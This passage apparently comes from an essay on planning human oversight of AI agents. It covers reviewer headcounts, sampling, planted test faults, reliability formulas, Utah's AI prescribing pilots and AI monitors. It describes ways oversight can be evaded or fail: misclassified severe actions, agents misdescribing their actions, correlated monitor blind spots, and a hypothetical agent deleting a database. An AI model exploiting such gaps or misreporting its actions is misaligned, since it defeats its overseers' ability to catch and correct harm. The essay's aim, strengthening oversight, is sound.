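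Even with equal numbers of successful appeals, some people who deserved to return may have given up before finishing the form. The written answers might have helped others make a better case, which would have made up for the loss. This matters because appeals are also a check on the moderators, who would have less work if nobody appealed.

The questions may also deter fewer people now. A chatbot can write a thoughtful apology in seconds, so *c* is falling again, as it has for pull requests. Filters based on effort will probably last longest where the effort is hard to delegate, such as talking to a moderator in person, but that also takes the moderator's time.

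Newcomers could start taking part in a project by reviewing other people's changes. Chiang argues that outsiders should help review changes, write tests that reproduce bugs and describe problems clearly, and that projects should treat this work as a contribution. Lamb already gives priority to pull requests that other contributors have approved. Such a rule gives newcomers who want attention for their own code a reason to read someone else's first. They might approve a friend's bad code in return for a favour, but the maintainers would see how they review before deciding whether to give them any authority.

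## Planning a lasting roster for AI oversight

Volunteer maintainers can let pull requests wait for weeks, but a company that wants its AI agents to keep working has to decide in advance how much of their work people will check, and then keep enough reviewers to check it.

### How many reviewers the work takes

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 reviewable actions a day, such as changing a customer's record or issuing a refund, and a careful review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day. If one person can review carefully for four hours a day, the company needs 125 reviewers every day.

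Four hours may be too long, because it means 80 reviews, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands once they had seen 50 prompts. The agents also work at weekends. If they run every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, filling 125 places takes 208 reviewers.

The company could instead review a random 5% of actions. That is 500 actions, or 25 hours of work, which seven people can do. Suppose one action in 1,000 has the same fault, such as a refund under the wrong rule. The chance that *n* randomly chosen actions include at least one of these is

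1 − 0.999^n

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 actions, or six days of sampling. By then the agents have issued about 60 bad refunds, so sampling suits mistakes that the company can correct afterwards.

The formula doesn't include the total number of actions. If the agents' output grew tenfold, the same seven people would still probably find the fault within six days, although the company would have about 600 refunds to correct. Sampling therefore partly solves Naito's problem, in which output grows until reviewers run out of time.

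Sampling works only for faults that recur. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, a 5% sample misses that action 95% of the time, and finding it the next day doesn't bring the data back. Somebody has to approve every action of this kind before it happens. The last column of the table assumes that 200 of the 10,000 daily actions could do severe harm and that each of these takes ten minutes to review.

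| | Review everything | Review a random 5% | Approve 200 severe actions and sample 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review a day | 500 | 25 | 58 |
| Reviewers needed each day | 125 | 7 | 15 |
| People on the roster | 208 | 12 | 25 |
| New hires a year if 40% leave | 83 | 5 | 10 |

The mixed plan depends on sorting actions correctly, because a severe action that is misclassified again has a 95% chance of going unseen. Sorting by type, such as every payment above a certain amount, is safer than relying on the agent's own description of what it is doing. The company can also reduce the number of severe actions. If it keeps good backups, it can reverse most deletions, and if the agent has no access to the bank account, there are no payments to approve.

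### Replacing the people who leave

With 40% of the roster leaving each year, the average reviewer stays for two and a half years, and about a third of the roster has been there for less than a year. If a new reviewer needs three months of training, the company that reviews everything has about 21 people in training at any time, on top of its 208 reviewers.

If a company hires 60 people a year instead of 83, its roster will settle at 150 people, who can supply about 362 of the 500 hours. They could leave more than a quarter of the actions unreviewed, which somebody would notice. Or they could spend just over two minutes on each action instead of three, and every action would still be logged as approved by a person.

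Reviewers also need time away from reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do the underlying task without AI, so they remain able to judge it. If this takes one working day in ten, the roster of 25 has to grow to 28. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest sharing long or high-stakes tasks between shifts and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. These ideas come mostly from research on older kinds of automation, so it isn't clear how much each would help people who oversee agents.

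### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every fault they look at, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the company's reviewers caught faults at that rate, checking the 5% sample would take about 44 days to reach a 95% chance of catching the refund fault, and requiring advance approval for every severe action would stop only about one disaster in seven.

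A company can measure how many faults its reviewers catch by planting some in the queue. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, mixes posts with known answers into its review queues. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. The software must also prevent planted commands from running, even if a reviewer approves them.

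Planting one fault a day among the 80 actions a reviewer checks takes little more than 1% of her time. If she catches 15 out of 20 in a month, her true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so it would be unfair to rank reviewers on one month's results. If 15 reviewers together catch 225 out of 300, the range for the group's rate is about 70% to 80%, which is precise enough for planning.

Other signals are easier to collect but ambiguous. If reviewers start to disagree with an agent less often, they may be getting tired or the agent may be getting better. If they catch a smaller share of planted faults, a better agent is a much less likely explanation.

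Reviewers may learn to recognise planted faults and keep missing real ones. With one real fault in 1,000 actions, a reviewer who sees 80 actions a day meets a real fault about once in 12 working days, so more than 90% of the faults in her queue are planted. The test's author can also plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people tend to game a measure once it becomes a target.

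It would help if someone outside the review team wrote the tests and changed them often, though this adds another small oversight duty. Dismissing people for missing a test would usually be counterproductive, since it would add to attrition and give everyone a reason to focus on spotting the tests.

### Including human review in an agent's reliability

A company also needs to know how much reliability its reviewers add. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to work this out. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI developers. In their main example, an agent completes each case and states how confident it is, and any case below a chosen level of confidence goes to a person. The share of cases that end up correct is

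R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the company accepts without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Users of the method have to measure h or state openly that they have assumed it.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used half the questions to choose each system's confidence level and the other half to check whether the system and human review together reliably reached 76% accuracy. Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate (72.8% and 72.5%). But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to meet the target and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. A company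 that chose between them on accuracy alone could need a third more reviewers.

No people reviewed the cases, though. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time (h = 0.9), so no arrangement in their study could be more than 90% reliable. They also calculated how accurate reviewers had to be for each system to qualify. The minimum was 69% with Claude Opus 5 and 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna, so the arrangement with GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if tired reviewers slipped from 90% to 85%, even though the agent had not changed.

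Planted faults are one way to estimate h, as long as they resemble the cases that people get. The cases an agent is unsure about may be harder than average, so a score from ordinary cases could overstate how well reviewers do. The estimate also goes out of date, because at 40% attrition a third of the reviewers behind it will have left within a year.

### A real schedule for relaxing review

In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health to start a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule.

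| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the system must reach 95% agreement with the physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

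Routine reviews fall from two per patient to one, and then to one for every ten patients. Leaving aside escalations and side effects, the physicians who managed the first stage could cover 20 times as many patients in the third.

The early stages can find only common faults. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. If the third stage produced 1,000 prescriptions a month, the 10% sample would take about 30 months to reach a 95% chance of including such a fault.

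That may be acceptable for acne, because the AI system handles only treatments applied to the skin and patients can report side effects themselves. The company's medical adviser also told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. But the same schedule would be a bad choice for an agent that can delete a database.

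The 95% agreement condition also has a weakness. A physician who approves everything agrees with the system 100% of the time, so disengaged reviewers would make the system look ready for less review. Using two independent physicians in the first stage reduces this risk, and a few planted prescriptions would test for it directly.

Full review can also last longer than a company expects. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In May 2026, Doctronic published results for the first five months. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November.

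Those results show how much an agreement rate depends on the way people count it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system would fail a 95% rule like the one in the acne pilot by the first count but pass by the second.

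### Legal duties towards reviewers

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office published draft legislation that would define "meaningful review" of a medical AI system. A licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, with the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five things that would not count:

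- checking only a sample of outputs;
- looking at an output only once the patient already has it;
- making sure merely that the software worked or that nobody left a form unfinished;
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

By this definition, the second and third stages of the acne pilot have no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a temporary agreement with the state, which both pilots already have. The last item would make workload part of the legal test, although lawyers could dispute whether 80 prescriptions a day is too many. The office has asked for comments on the draft, which is for the 2027 legislative session.

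Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per person. A company could give seven well-trained people with full authority the work of 125, though a regulator might reasonably object that they lacked support. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance rules in general for specifying what overseers must be able to do but barely addressing whether they realistically can.

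### Who chooses and replaces the reviewers

At 40% attrition, whoever does the hiring will have chosen more than half of the roster within two years, without dismissing anyone. This matters more when the roster is small. Reviewing the 5% sample instead of everything cuts the workload, but it also leaves 12 people, rather than 208, with the power to decide what counts as a fault.

Utah's pilots divide this power among several parties. Doctronic's own physicians produced the first results on its system, and the state then began an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract for the acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring but provides for state-vetted outside auditors.

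In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state invited the board to review the data, but the board can only advise, while the AI office can change or cancel the pilot. An office that sets up a pilot may be slower to end it than a board that didn't, though the department says its only interest in the outcome is finding the best policy.

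The team that runs the agents knows what skills reviewers need, but it also wants its work approved, so another department should choose the reviewers and a lottery should assign the cases. Reviewers and an outside body, such as a regulator or auditor, should see the workload per reviewer, the share of decisions that the busiest few people make, and the results of the planted tests.

The outside body also needs the power to order a new roster if those figures become alarming. It shouldn't pick the new reviewers itself, because it could fill the roster with its own allies. The company should have to give a written reason for dropping any reviewer. Otherwise, a manager could quietly remove the strictest reviewers to avoid having to overrule them.

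Having a second person review one case in ten would add 10% to the workload, but it would reveal a reviewer whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. This work takes time and money, and a company with three reviewers can't have a separate department for each job, but it could still show customers its review figures.

### AI reviewers as relief

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 actions and pass only the 300 most suspicious to people. Reviewing those at three minutes each would take 15 hours, a day's work for four people. The AI reviewer might also be more accurate, since Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers mostly approved. A company with tired reviewers and results like these would struggle to justify not using one.

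An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks, or as another AI reviewer. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 11% of dangerous actions. Together they miss only 1.2% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 11% if they share an underlying model and miss exactly the same actions. A company can plant faults to measure how much their mistakes overlap. If each reviewer misses 11 of 100 planted faults, about one should escape both by chance. If nine do, the company is paying for a second reviewer that catches little the first one misses.

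An agent's confidence in its own work is a weak guide to whether the work is right. Chatrath and colleagues measured how well each agent's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71. Even in the half of cases where GPT-5.4 was most confident, it was wrong about 21% of the time. An agent therefore shouldn't be the only judge of when it needs help, though a separate AI reviewer may well do better.

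People also need to review a random sample of the actions the AI reviewer lets through. If they see only the 300 actions it refers to them, they will never see the faults it misses, and its record will look perfect. Sampling 5% of the other 9,700 actions brings the work to about 39 hours a day, so the company needs ten reviewers instead of four.

Whoever configures the AI reviewer gains power over all the human reviewers. Changing one setting so that the AI sends people 200 actions a day instead of 300 takes 100 daily decisions away from them, even if nobody resigns. Utah's draft would let patients sue anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure a medical system that acts before a clinician reviews its output. The threat of a lawsuit would encourage care, but reviewers might still not know that a setting had changed. The company could therefore log every change where reviewers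 can see it and require approval from someone outside the team that benefits from fewer interruptions.

The company also needs a plan in case its AI reviewer fails or the supplier withdraws it. Reviewing all 10,000 daily actions would then take 125 people a day, and the company would have ten. It could not hire and train the other 115 in time, so it would have to limit the agents to the 800 or so actions a day that ten people can check.
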